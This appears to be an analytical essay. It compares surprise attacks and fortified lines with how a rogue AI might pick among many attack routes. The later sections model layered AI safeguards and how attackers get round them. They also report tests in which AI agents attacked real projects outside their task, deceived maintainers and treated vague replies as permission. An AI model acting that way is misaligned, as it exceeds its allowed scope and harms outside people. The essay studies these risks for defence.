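Better intelligence may not prevent surprise if the evidence is usually there already. Richard Betts argued in *Surprise Attack* (1982) that intelligence services generally warn of attacks, and that surprise succeeds because political leaders do not believe them or do not act in time. His cases include Pearl Harbor, the Korean War and three wars between Israel and its Arab neighbours.

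Stalin's failure to expect the invasion fits this argument well, since he received many warnings and dismissed them. The argument explains less well why defenders misjudge where an attack will come, because a leader who believes a warning and acts on it promptly can still send his troops to the wrong place. In November 1941 the commanders in Hawaii received an official war warning that pointed to South-East Asia. General Short's precautions against sabotage were a poor response, but he was responding to what his superiors had told him.

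In *Surprise Attack* (1988), Ephraim Kam, a former senior analyst for the Israeli defence ministry, puts more weight on the analysts than Betts does. He considers forecasting a war the hardest task in strategic intelligence, and describes how biased judgement, organisational obstacles, and political and military pressures combine to mislead people. He compares eleven attacks, from the German invasion of Denmark and Norway in 1940 to the Egyptian and Syrian attack of 1973. According to *Strategic Surprise*, a paper from the Israeli research institute INSS, he counts a victim as surprised if it misjudges when, where or how the enemy will strike. Under this definition, the United States was surprised at Pearl Harbor even though it expected war.

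Uri Bar-Joseph, an Israeli scholar of intelligence failures, blames individuals more than Kam does. Siman-Tov (2022) writes in *Sudden Attack*, a review of Bar-Joseph's book on 1941, Korea and 1973, that Bar-Joseph holds the heads of Israeli intelligence personally responsible for the collapse of warning in 1973. If particular people failed, a government can appoint better ones, but if Kam is right, their successors will face most of the same difficulties.

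### The defenders who guessed right

All of these writers chose mainly cases in which the attacker achieved surprise. Such a sample can show how defenders go wrong, but not how often they do. War Room, the online journal of the US Army War College, points out that thwarted attacks are far more numerous and draw less attention.

Six months after Pearl Harbor, the American navy correctly predicted that the Japanese would attack Midway, an atoll in the central Pacific, even though they also sent a force against the Aleutian Islands, far to the north. American codebreakers had identified the target, and carriers were waiting. Many of the habits that misled the navy in 1941 must still have existed in June 1942, so they alone cannot explain why it failed at Pearl Harbor and succeeded at Midway. Better information about the target probably made most of the difference.

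Counting defenders' right and wrong guesses would be difficult even with complete records, because attackers respond to the defences they see. A defender who correctly expects an attack at one place and strengthens it may cause the enemy to strike elsewhere. Historians will then record a wrong guess, although the forecast was right when the defender made it. Rundstedt's forecast of a landing near Calais may partly be an example of this.

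Deception appears in 56 of Whaley's 67 strategic cases, or 84 per cent, but nearly every case had to involve either deception or surprise to be included. To correct for this kind of selection, Skeffington drew a random sample of 40 battles in *Military Deception in Focus*. He found deception in 30 to 53 per cent of them, compared with earlier estimates of over 80 per cent. His small sample leaves a wide margin of error, and he did not measure how often defenders guessed the right place.

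*The Victims of Success* (2025) compares several intelligence failures with a success, Israel's victory in 1967, and concludes that complacency after earlier successes is the most plausible cause of surprise. The comparison is weak because Israel struck first in 1967 and did not have to guess where an attack would come.

Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. The message about five areas of Pearl Harbor looks decisive now, but Tokyo also asked for reports on ships at Manila, Panama and ports on the American west coast. *The Primary Purpose of National Estimating* (Ford, 1991) includes an intelligence estimate dated 4 December 1941 that confidently predicts attacks on British and Dutch targets in South-East Asia. The estimate is almost certainly imaginary, since the United States did not produce estimates of this kind until 1950. Its main judgement was still South-East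 Asia, even with fifty years of hindsight.

A year after the attack of 7 October 2023, CTC Sentinel (2024), a journal published at West Point, noted that much about it was still uncertain, and that even Hamas leaders were reportedly surprised at how easily their men broke through the Gaza barrier. If so, Israeli officers who thought the plan beyond Hamas's abilities were not alone in underestimating it, and their mistake was to have so little ready in case they were wrong.

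Defenders who guess wrong do not always lose. In February 2022 the Ukrainian army expected the main Russian attack in the Donbas, in the east, and had its best brigades there. Russian columns advanced on Kyiv from Belarus, where they greatly outnumbered the defenders, but the Ukrainians held the city. A study that covered only successful attacks would miss this case.

Some recent researchers try to judge such episodes more fairly. Ikani's *Beyond the Binary* places warnings on a scale from full success to complete failure. In the earlier *An analytical framework for postmortems of European foreign policy*, Ikani, Guttmann and Meyer ask who was surprised, how and when, and whether the officials should have been. They propose six tests of performance and three kinds of excuse. These distinctions are useful for cases like Barbarossa, where a single verdict of "failure" would cover both the staff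 officers who chose the right direction and the leader who overruled them.

### Planning for a wrong guess

After the surprise attack of 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up an office to argue against the prevailing view. The office still existed in 2023, when the army was surprised again. One failure in fifty years doesn't prove it useless, because nobody knows how many smaller mistakes it prevented. But colleagues can easily discount objections from people whose job is to object, and a devil's advocate does not command troops. Modern War Institute's *Surprise, Surprise* recommends a wider culture of contrarian thinking and says intelligence services should learn from their successes as well as their failures.

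When analysts discovered that a tank or an airfield was a dummy, they usually just deleted it from the map. Whaley thought they should plot all the dummies on a separate map, because the pattern might show where the enemy wanted them to look. They would first have to photograph the dummies, which the Germans hardly did before Normandy.

Analysts also have to decide how sure they must be before they speak. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* presents a decision model, applied to Pearl Harbor, in which an analyst can alert her superior now or wait for better evidence. Her choice depends partly on how fast the crisis is moving and on what she thinks the superior wants. Waiting improves the warning but leaves less time to act on it, and a warning about the direction of an attack is worth much less after the troops have moved.

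None of these methods can make the forecast reliable, so a defender also needs a plan that still works if the forecast is wrong. Whaley warned that covering every possibility makes sense only if the defender's survival is at stake and it is as many times stronger than the enemy as there are places to cover. Few defenders are that strong, but some precautions take few resources. At Pearl Harbor, installing torpedo nets and dispersing aircraft would have taken little compared with the value of the ships, and would have helped against a raid that nobody considered likely.

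A reserve that can go to either place also protects against a wrong guess, but it takes more resources. In late June 1941 the Soviet command ordered two armies that had been assembling in Ukraine to move north to Smolensk, on the road to Moscow. They arrived piecemeal from the end of June, too late to save the troops surrounded near Minsk, but they helped slow the German advance during July.

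## Fortified lines that held: Kursk, Korea and southern Ukraine

Two years after the Soviet command rushed armies to Smolensk, Germany attacked the bulge in the front around Kursk. This time six fresh Soviet armies were already waiting behind it, and the Germans failed to break through. No army has invaded across the fortified border between North and South Korea since 1953. In 2023 Russian lines in southern Ukraine stopped an offensive that Ukraine and its allies had prepared for months.

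### Kursk, July 1943

By the spring of 1943 the front bulged westwards around Kursk for about 250 kilometres from north to south. If German tanks attacked both ends of the bulge and met in the middle, they would trap the Soviet armies inside. Zhukov predicted such an attack in a report to Stalin on 8 April, and spies and decoded German messages supported his prediction. Stalin decided to let the Germans attack first. Hitler approved the final plan only on 18 June, so Soviet troops and civilians had nearly three months to dig defences.

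According to *Soviet Defensive Tactics at Kursk, July 1943* (Glantz, 1986), the Soviet armies holding the bulge prepared three defensive belts, and the two army groups they belonged to added two more behind. The first belt had three positions, with trenches up to six kilometres back from the front line. The second belt lay ten to fifteen kilometres behind the first. Infantry and mines protected clusters of anti-tank guns on the routes that tanks were likely to take.

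Glantz gives 1,500 anti-tank and 1,700 anti-personnel mines per kilometre of front. The Dupuy Institute's *Mines at Kursk I* (2018) calculates a somewhat lower average for 175 kilometres of the front, and notes that this is only two rows, with a mine about every metre in each. The second belt had one mine every five to ten metres. A minefield that thin could slow tanks while guns fired at them, but could hardly stop them by itself. Engineers therefore kept mines in reserve and laid them in front of the German tanks during the battle. By Soviet figures, one army's engineers laid 9,000 on 6 July, and the Germans lost 88 tanks and assault guns to them that day, though Soviet claims of this kind tended to be high.

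The Soviet command knew that the attack would come at the bulge, but not exactly where. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Mine Effectiveness (Mines at Kursk III)* (2018), one army in the south spread its anti-tank mines fairly evenly, laying 828 to 1,200 per kilometre in front of each of its four forward divisions. Soviet commanders seem to have expected the heavier attack in the north, but the Germans used about 1,500 tanks and assault guns in the south and 1,200 in the north.

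The Soviets could withstand this mistake because a third army group, the Steppe Front, stood in reserve behind the other two with over 1,600 tanks. The Soviet side had about 1.9 million men and 5,100 tanks for the defensive battle, compared with about 780,000 men and 2,900 tanks on the German side.

The Germans attacked on 5 July. In the north they advanced between two and twelve kilometres in a week. Much of the fighting there was over a railway station at Ponyri, in the second belt, which changed hands repeatedly. In the south a German armoured corps broke through two Soviet divisions in just over a day, and the deepest advance reached about 35 kilometres. But the Soviet commander in the south released a tank army late on the first day, whereas French headquarters in 1940 had still been unsure where the main German attack was three days into the invasion. On 12 July another tank army, from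 the Steppe Front, counterattacked near Prokhorovka.

Glantz wrote in 1986 that this battle broke the back of the German assault. Later counts of tank losses make that hard to accept as a description of the day's fighting. The Soviets lost about 340 of their 616 tanks and self-propelled guns. The Germans lost between 43 and 80 of their 294, and some of those were only damaged. The Germans stopped for reasons beyond this battle. On the same day Soviet armies attacked towards Orel, threatening the rear of the northern German force, and the Allies had landed in Sicily two days before. Hitler called off the offensive on 13 July. Where his tanks had broken through the prepared defensive belts, they still faced fresh Soviet armies, and he had no comparable reserve.

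The defenders also suffered very heavy losses at Kursk. In the defensive phase the Soviets lost about 178,000 men to Germany's 54,000, and at least five times as many tanks. But good fortifications and good intelligence kept the Germans from surrounding the troops in the bulge, and the Soviet army could replace its losses.

The Germans could have attacked elsewhere or waited. Manstein, who commanded the southern attack at Kursk and whose idea had sent the tanks to Sedan in 1940, had earlier suggested letting the Soviets advance and then striking their flank. But Hitler wanted to destroy the armies in the bulge, so he had to attack there, and the same aim had made the location obvious to Zhukov.

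### Korea since 1953

The armistice of 27 July 1953 created a demilitarised zone across the Korean peninsula, four kilometres wide and about 250 long. Both sides have heavily fortified its edges. The southern side has fences, sensors, minefields, guard posts and concrete anti-tank walls. Engineers can also block some roads by blowing down concrete blocks that hang over them. Most of the South Korean army is stationed behind these defences, and the United States has kept about 28,500 troops in the country in recent years.

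The sea covers both flanks, as the ocean and the Tagus did at Torres Vedras, and the South Korean and American navies are far stronger than North Korea's. Mountains fill much of the east, so an army with tanks has only a few good routes to Seoul, which is about 50 kilometres from the zone. Both sides know those routes. The defenders cannot retreat far, because roughly half of South Korea's people live in and around the capital.

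No army has attacked these works in force, so it is hard to say how much of the long peace is due to them. In June 1950 South Korea had few fortifications, no tanks and almost no American troops, and North Korea took Seoul in three days. South Korea then lacked both the works and the alliance, so the invasion does not show which of them would have made the difference.

The last two years of the Korean War are more informative. From mid-1951 both armies fought from trenches and tunnels in the hills, and repeated assaults moved the front only a few kilometres. Deterrence had already failed by then, so the front must have held mostly because of the fortifications and the troops and guns behind them.

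The American alliance probably did more than the fortifications to prevent a new war. North Korea might hope to break through a line, but it could not expect to defeat the United States, which signed a defence treaty with South Korea in 1953 and kept nuclear weapons there from 1958 to 1991. North Korea did not invade after the weapons left, but the American guarantee remained. The fortifications helped by making it unlikely that the North could seize Seoul quickly and then offer peace before American reinforcements arrived.

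North Korean leaders looked for other ways across. In January 1968, 31 commandos cut through the fence in an American-held sector and walked to Seoul to kill President Park Chung-hee. Police stopped them less than a kilometre from his residence, and nearly all of them died. Later that year about 120 more landed from boats on the east coast. The South strengthened the fence and its coastal defences, and North Korean agents increasingly came by sea. In 1996 a North Korean submarine ran aground near the eastern port of Gangneung, and South Korean troops hunted its crew for seven weeks.

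Between 1974 and 1990 the South also found four tunnels under the zone. By some estimates the larger ones could have let thousands of soldiers through in an hour, which would have put infantry behind the fortifications at the start of a war. The tunnels were a more serious threat to the line itself than submarines or commandos on foot, because they could have helped bring in an occupying army, which the other two could never have done.

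The line does not protect Seoul from shells or missiles. North Korea keeps long-range guns within reach of the city and has had nuclear weapons since 2006. South Korea relies on missile defence and the threat of retaliation to counter them.

### Southern Ukraine, 2023

Ukraine's summer 2023 offensive tested a fortified line much more directly. It aimed to reach the Sea of Azov and cut the land route between Russia and occupied Crimea. In *Preliminary Lessons from Ukraine’s Offensive Operations, 2022–23*, Watling, Danylyuk and Reynolds (2024) reconstruct the planning from Ukrainian General Staff data, and they say their account is not impartial. The General Staff considered five routes.

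| Route | Attraction | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| East, around Bakhmut | Most room to manoeuvre | No objective likely to change the war |
| South across the river Dnipro | Went round most of the Russian works | Supplies would have to cross the river under fire |
| South along the Dnipro | Avoided the densest works, on ground many officers knew | Two river crossings, a narrow front and a nuclear power station close by |
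| Orikhiv to Tokmak and Melitopol | Shorter way to cut the land route | Slightly the strongest works |
| Velyka Novosilka to Berdiansk | Slightly weaker works | Much further to go |

The Ukrainian staff chose the Tokmak route for the main effort, as the Russians had expected. The Russians had studied the same ground, read Ukrainian and Western statements about a spring offensive, and obtained details from leaked American documents. Only a few Ukrainian brigades had the equipment for such an attack, so Russian intelligence could track those and guess the rest of the plan.

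Russia had built three defence lines in southern Ukraine, about 30 kilometres deep in all, and had 105,000 troops who could fight in the sector. The Ukrainian plan depended on breaking through before Russia could respond in full. Twelve brigades were to reach Tokmak within seven days, meeting only about 30 per cent of those troops on the way. However, Ukraine's partners were slow to send equipment, and many of the brigades were new and had trained for only a few weeks. The planners went ahead anyway, hoping that the shock of the first attack would make the Russians run.

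The main attack began in daylight on the morning of 4 June, about three hours after the opening bombardment. The Russians had deepened their minefields from 120 metres to as much as 500 in places, according to *Seizing the Initiative in Ukraine*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington research institute. The leading Ukrainian force had ten mine-clearing vehicles, which Russian missile crews targeted first. When the leading vehicle in a cleared lane stopped, the ones behind could not turn round without hitting mines, and Russian guns shelled them.

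Infantry then advanced on foot and took some trenches, often losing them again to counterattacks. Small Russian drones attacked supply vehicles, and larger ones kept Ukrainian guns too far back to support the infantry well. In July Ukraine committed the units it had reserved for exploiting a breakthrough. Once those units were fighting, the Russians no longer had to worry about an attack elsewhere and could replace tired regiments with fresh ones.

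CSIS compared the pace with that of Ukraine's two offensives of 2022.

| Offensive | Russian defences | Average advance per day |
|---|---|---|
| Kharkiv, 2022 | Hastily dug | 7,500 metres |
| Kherson, 2022 | Prepared, but limited by time and resources | 590 metres |
| Robotyne, on the road to Tokmak, 2023 | Extensively fortified | 90 metres |

Ukrainian troops had advanced 7.6 kilometres around Robotyne by late August, and about 10 kilometres south of Velyka Novosilka. They gained little more before the offensive petered out in November. Their deepest advance in the south was still under 20 kilometres, and Melitopol was nearly 80 kilometres from where they had started. According to War on the Rocks, Russia took slightly more land than Ukraine over the year.

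### Depth and reserves, or new weapons?

Before the offensive began, Stephen Biddle, an American scholar of military power, argued in *Ukraine and the Future of Offensive Maneuver* (2022) that since about 1917 attackers have rarely broken quickly through a deep, well-prepared and well-supplied defence with a reserve behind it. Kursk was one of his examples. Rapid victories, such as Germany's in 1940 and Israel's in 1967, came against defenders who lacked at least one of these strengths. By this account, changes in weapons matter less than how both sides use them.

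Biddle's best evidence, in *How Russia Stopped Ukraine's Momentum*, is a comparison of Ukraine's successes in 2022 with its failure in 2023. Drones, satellites and precision weapons were present in both years, so they cannot by themselves explain the difference. But the Russian defences had changed from shallow and thinly manned to deep and well manned.

This is a strong argument, but the word "present" leaves out how much conditions had changed. Small attack drones were far more common in 2023 than a year earlier, and Russian jamming had improved. Watling and colleagues report that Excalibur, an American guided artillery shell, was about 70 per cent effective early in the war but hit its aiming point only 6 per cent of the time by August 2023. Modern War Institute's *The Dead Zone and the Empty Battlefield* describes a contested strip between the armies where even spreading troops out protects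 them less than it used to, because precision weapons have become plentiful.

Later fighting is difficult for Biddle's theory to explain too. In 2024 and 2025 Ukraine was short of infantry and often held its front with small, scattered groups of men and few reserves. The theory suggests that Russia should have broken through such a line, yet for most of that time its troops advanced slowly. Biddle could reasonably answer that drones reaching many kilometres behind the front are themselves a kind of depth, but this would attribute more to the new weapons than his original argument did.

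Other critics blame Ukrainian choices. Some American officers wanted Ukraine to put everything into one southern attack instead of also fighting around Bakhmut. CSIS doubts that this would have helped, because Russia would have moved more troops south. Watling and colleagues think the original plan could have reached Tokmak if all twelve brigades had been trained and equipped for it. The two views differ less than they seem to, because both depend on whether Ukraine could have reached Tokmak before Russian reinforcements did.

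### Russia's own Kursk border, August 2024

In a July 2024 report, Watling and colleagues judged that Ukraine could not mount new offensives in the foreseeable future and urged much better secrecy and deception. On 6 August, Ukrainian brigades crossed into Russia's Kursk region. Ukraine had told almost nobody beforehand, not even most of its allies.

Border guards and young conscripts held much of that frontier. Russia had spent heavily on fortifications there, but prosecutors later accused the region's former governor, Alexei Smirnov, of involvement in stealing some of the money. Within about a week Ukraine claimed roughly 1,000 square kilometres, far more than it had gained in the south during the whole previous summer. Russia had the same drones and kinds of mines as in the south. The difference was that it had few troops on this part of the border and no strong reserve nearby, and did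 not expect an attack. The Institute for the Study of War's *Putin Is Vulnerable, Western Policy Masks Russian Weakness*, written soon after the crossing, describes the Kremlin as slow to react.

The Ukrainians could not turn the surprise into a lasting advantage. Russia eventually gathered a large force, including several thousand North Korean soldiers, and retook the town of Sudzha in March 2025. Ukraine had also hoped to draw Russian troops away from the Donbas, but Russia kept attacking there. Russia responded slowly, but because the region was large and mostly rural, it could take back the land it lost through the delay.

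### New works on NATO's eastern border

Poland and the Baltic states (Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania) have drawn on this war in planning their border defences. In January 2024 the Baltic defence ministers agreed to build a Baltic Defence Line facing Russia and Belarus. In May the Polish government announced East Shield, a 10 billion złoty (about 2.3 billion euro) programme for its borders with Belarus and the Russian territory of Kaliningrad.

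Both plans combine anti-tank ditches, concrete obstacles and bunkers with forests, rivers and marshes. East Shield also includes sensors and defences against drones. Estonia planned about 600 small bunkers, each for roughly ten soldiers. Its army would keep wire and mines in nearby depots and lay them only in a crisis. This would spare farmers disruption in peacetime, but the line would depend on the order to lay them coming in time.

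Poland finished a first demonstration stretch near the Kaliningrad border in November 2024. All four countries, and Finland, have since left the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. Poland's withdrawal was the last to take effect, in February 2026. Poland planned to complete East Shield in 2028, and Estonia aimed for the end of 2027. The works are therefore still unfinished in the autumn of 2026, and an invader would meet prepared sectors with open ground between them.

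None of the four governments claims its fortifications will stop an invasion without an army. Polish planners want theirs to slow and channel an attacker, protect Polish troops and help them move. Baltic officials put more weight on holding the border. In 2022 Kaja Kallas, then Estonia's prime minister, complained that NATO's plans would let Russia overrun her country and liberate it only after 180 days. Civilians had been killed in Ukrainian towns under Russian occupation, and the same could happen in Estonia before it was liberated. Estonia is about the size of Denmark, so it also has little ground to give up, even temporarily.

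That makes the Baltic line a form of preclusive defence that will need troops close behind it. Since 2017 NATO has kept multinational units in the Baltic states and Poland, and Germany is building up a permanent brigade in Lithuania. Larger reinforcements would have to come by sea or through the Suwałki Gap, a strip of land less than 100 kilometres wide between Kaliningrad and Belarus. The ditches and bunkers can give those reinforcements more time to arrive, but an attacker who closed the gap early would lengthen NATO's response time without attacking most of the line.

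## Does a rogue AI have the attacker's choice of route?

An army can attack the Baltic states only along routes that NATO planners can find on a map. Many people who work on AI safety fear that a rogue AI would have much more choice. It might break into computer networks, help someone make a dangerous pathogen, persuade people to act for it, or shut down power and water supplies. Defenders would have to guard every route, and a strong safeguard on one might only send the AI to another.

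Nobody has reported an AI system trying to seize power by any of these means. The evidence consists of reasoning, simple mathematical models, and tests in which AI systems attacked computer networks.

### One weak route is enough

The argument holds even if the AI is not better than people at everything. Suppose a country protects itself well against hacking, persuasion and sabotage but badly against engineered disease. An AI that was worse than its opponents at the first three could still win if one success in biology let it threaten enough people to make governments give in. Spending more on network security would not stop it, just as strengthening the direct road did not stop an invader who had already chosen the hills.

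Defenders also have to obey the law. A company that finds a hostile AI on someone else's computer usually has no right to break in and stop it, whereas the AI can steal money, passwords and computing time. But defenders have some advantages that a hostile AI lacks, such as police powers and public trust.

Developers replace their models often, so an AI that waited until it was sure of winning might lose its only chance. This weakens the objection that a capable AI would wait. An AI forced to act early could use only the routes it was already good at, so it would have fewer to choose from.

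The argument holds only if there is at least one route on which a single success would be decisive, and the AI can find and use it. Attackers do not always know where the defence is weak. For example, the Mongols who returned to Gubeikou in 1554 expected the old wall but found a higher one.

For software alone, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists nine arguments that favour attackers and nine that favour defenders. Attackers need only one successful campaign, and they choose whom to strike, when, and for what purpose. Defenders design and monitor their networks and can limit the damage from a break-in. Lohn concluded that the field was too varied for a single answer about which side AI would help.

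### Weak divisions on a quiet front

Software also offers an attacker many routes, because some organisations defend themselves far worse than others. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call those that run old software, employ few security staff and install updates late "trailing-edge organizations". They cite British government figures from 2025 showing that only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40 per cent used two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), and 19 per cent had given staff any security training in the past year.

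Most of these organisations have escaped serious attack. Murphy and Stone attribute this mainly to a shortage of skilled criminals, who had to do much of the work by hand and risked arrest. Neglecting security was therefore a fairly reasonable way to save money, as was posting a badly trained division at Sedan behind a forest that was supposed to take a week to cross. Murphy and Stone expect AI to make attacks so cheap that criminals will go after targets they used to ignore.

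In 2017 the malicious program WannaCry locked the files on hundreds of thousands of computers, two months after Microsoft had released the update that would have protected them. In March of that year the credit-reporting company Equifax learned of a flaw in software it used. Its staff began updating its systems at once but missed one old web application. Attackers got in through that application in May, and Equifax took 76 days to notice. They stole records on about 148 million Americans. An audit years earlier had recommended automatic updates and a full inventory of the company's systems.

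Murphy and Stone write about criminals who use AI, but a rogue AI in need of money or computers would have the same reason to pick weak targets. Robbing badly defended firms is still far from taking over a country. The greater danger is that small organisations run much of the critical infrastructure and supply larger organisations, so an attacker can reach better-defended targets through them. Lohn suggests that if expert-level AI became widely available, small organisations might become harder to attack than large ones, because they have fewer systems to protect.

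### Five layers and a hundred thousand attempts

Designers of AI safeguards usually build a layered defence, in which an attack must pass several safeguards in turn, such as training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, a filter on its output, and a person who reviews its work. If five layers each let through one attempt in ten, independently of the others, an attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing all five.

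Software can try many times. If each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, 100,000 attempts produce one success on average, but sometimes several and sometimes none, so the chance of at least one is about 63 per cent. An attacker that finds a route around three of the layers needs only 100 attempts for the same chance.

| Layers on the route | Chance per attempt | At least one success in 100 attempts | In 1,000 attempts | In 100,000 attempts |
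|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 63% |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | Almost certain |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | Almost certain |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 63% | Almost certain | Almost certain |

Lohn's *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) uses the same formula. If each of *n* layers fails with probability *p* and there are *N* attempts, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − (1 − *pⁿ*)^*N*. Lohn concludes, more hopefully, that a few more layers can make up for an enormous increase in attacks. In one of his examples, ten weak layers that each fail 43 per cent of the time hold the risk from five attacks to 0.1 per cent. By his formula, 27 such layers would do the same against five million attacks.

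Both conclusions are correct. If each layer stops nine attempts in ten, every layer the defender adds multiplies the number of attempts the attacker needs by ten, and every layer the attacker avoids divides it by ten. Lohn's result is reassuring only if the defender adds the layers on every route.

The formula also assumes that the layers fail independently. If they share a weakness, such as the same underlying software, and one attempt in a thousand exploits it to pass all five, the five layers protect only about as well as three independent ones. The attempts may not be independent either, which helps the defender. Lohn points out that automated attacks on a given target today typically all fail or all succeed, because they repeat one technique. A hundred thousand identical attempts are little more likely to succeed than one, but an AI might be able to vary them.

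An attacker that learns is much more dangerous. Lohn considers one that can always get past a layer again once it has broken it. It would need only about 45 failed attempts, on average, to get through the five layers in the table. The layers then only delay the attacker, which helps only if somebody notices the attempts. In his example, 100,000 attackers face 15 layers that each take about 20 attempts to break, and the defender has a 5 per cent chance of catching each attempt. The risk that any attacker gets through is under 5 per cent, and doubling the chance of detection would cut it to about one in a hundred million.

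Lohn assumes that attackers keep what they learn to themselves. That is reasonable for rival criminals but doubtful for copies of one AI.

A test whose results came out in December 2026 gave an accidental example of an attacker avoiding some of the layers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

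AISI had not planted a way in, but a mistake in the set-up let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Outside experts had helped build the network and review its security design, yet the mistake still got through, much as Villars's side had missed that a supposed marsh was a dry meadow.

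The result does not show that an AI could do the same to a real company, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and no security staff were watching the network. An official of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

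### Agents that left the assigned route

In the Zero Energy test, AISI told the models what to attack. Earlier in 2026, some agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had gone after targets nobody had assigned them.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that it ran 122 times in July with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents acted against real people and organisations outside the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Most were part of one agent's sustained attempt to get harmful code into a public software project by deceiving the people who ran it. A human reviewer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. One agent also left messages that later agents found and used, a kind of sharing that Lohn's model leaves out.

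In some runs, AISI's faulty instructions led agents to conclude that the task had no permitted solution, and AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules. If so, blocking the assigned route helped send the agents elsewhere, as Weng Wanda's walls had sent Altan Khan to Gubeikou. But this explains only part of the behaviour, because some agents left the assigned route even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

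The conditions were also unusual, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, called the attacks "entirely unsurprising" in those circumstances.

AISI then studied the same kind of behaviour in a simulation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the test's scope in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent, and GPT-5.5 in none. After AISI rewrote the instructions to state the limits more clearly, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally went beyond them. It often asked for permission first, received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as approval.

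These percentages don't estimate how often the model would do this in ordinary use. AISI had again switched off the safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation. OpenAI says Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions in its own evaluations. Both findings can be true, since a model might break fewer rules overall but more in one type of task. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticizes OpenAI for leaving the independent findings out of its launch announcement, although OpenAI's more technical system card described them.

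None of these agents was a rogue AI in the full sense, because they were pursuing a goal that people had given them, although they broke the limits on how to reach it. But the tests show that current systems can look for another route when the expected one is difficult, and that the other route may go through people instead of software.

### Where the comparison with fortifications fails

Qi Jiguang's builders had to put up nearly 1,200 towers one at a time, whereas a software company can send the same repair to all its customers within hours. Defenders also share what they learn about new attacks, often automatically. The advantage of fast repairs is smaller in practice because many customers install them late. A published repair also helps attackers find the flaw, and Murphy and Stone expect AI to shorten the time attackers need to exploit it.

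Network defenders can reshape the terrain far more than Vauban could, because they decide which machines connect to each other and can remove a route by leaving machines unconnected. Lohn's examples include keeping nuclear weapons off the open internet and using paper ballots in elections. Engineers can also prove mathematically that some software is secure, provided that the hardware and other assumptions hold. Routes through biology and persuasion are much harder to remove. Governments can restrict dangerous materials, but they cannot quickly make everyone immune to a new pathogen, because a new vaccine takes months. The comparison with a long frontier therefore fits biology and persuasion better than it fits software.

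An invading army usually has a home country behind it, but a rogue AI would start on computers that its opponents own and power. Lohn notes that an intruder in a network must either use the victim's machines or exchange data with its own, and both can reveal the intruder. The defenders can then cut the connection or shut off the power. To survive, the AI would have to control data centres or hide copies of itself in many places, and then guard those places as its opponents guard theirs. The most capable models need large, specialised computers, which limits where they can hide, but this protection will weaken if small models become as capable.

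A single breach also seldom gives an attacker lasting control. Ukrainian troops took Sudzha in 2024 and lost it the next year. An intruder that wants to stay in a network may have to break in again each time the defenders remove it. If a takeover required success against three separate targets, with an independent 63 per cent chance at each, the chance of succeeding at all three would be about 25 per cent. A single success can be enough when the harm is irreversible, as with the release of a dangerous pathogen. The many-routes argument is therefore strongest for biology, on which AISI's hacking tests provide no evidence.

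Defenders can also practise against the actual attacker. AISI ran GPT-6 Astra through its simulation many times before the public release, but Gamelin had no way to rehearse against Guderian before he crossed the Meuse. This practice is less useful if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

### Finding the last flaw

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in 2019 that the balance between attack and defence in computer security depends on how much both sides invest. In Murphy and Stone's summary, extra investment tends to help the attacker when the total is low and the defender when it is high. The attacker can use any flaw the defender has not found, but a fixed piece of software has a finite number of flaws, so a defender who searches hard enough could find them all.

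Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each search at random and find the same share of them. The defender repairs the flaws it finds, and the attacker can use any it finds that the defender missed.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use, on average | Chance that it can use at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | Almost certain |
| 50% | 25 | Almost certain |
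| 90% | 9 | Almost certain |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | About 10% |

When both sides search more for flaws, the attacker gains until each side has found half of them, and the defender gains after that. But an attacker who needs only one flaw is almost sure to have one until the defender has found nearly all of them. Finding nearly all of them is harder in real software, because every new version can add flaws. Some attacks need several flaws at once, though, which favours the defender.

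The assumption of random searching may be too pessimistic about the defender's chances. Lohn also considers the possibility that the better searcher finds every flaw the weaker one finds, and more. A defender with the stronger AI could then repair every flaw that the attacker might use. Companies could get this advantage by searching their software with a new model before anyone else has access to it. This head start would not help if the rogue AI were itself the newest and strongest model.

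Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument also requires the defender to keep investing, and many organisations do not. If the attacker finds 99 of the 100 flaws and a lagging firm repairs only 30, about 69 remain open to attack.

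## Are society's defences against rogue AI more like walls or like reserves?

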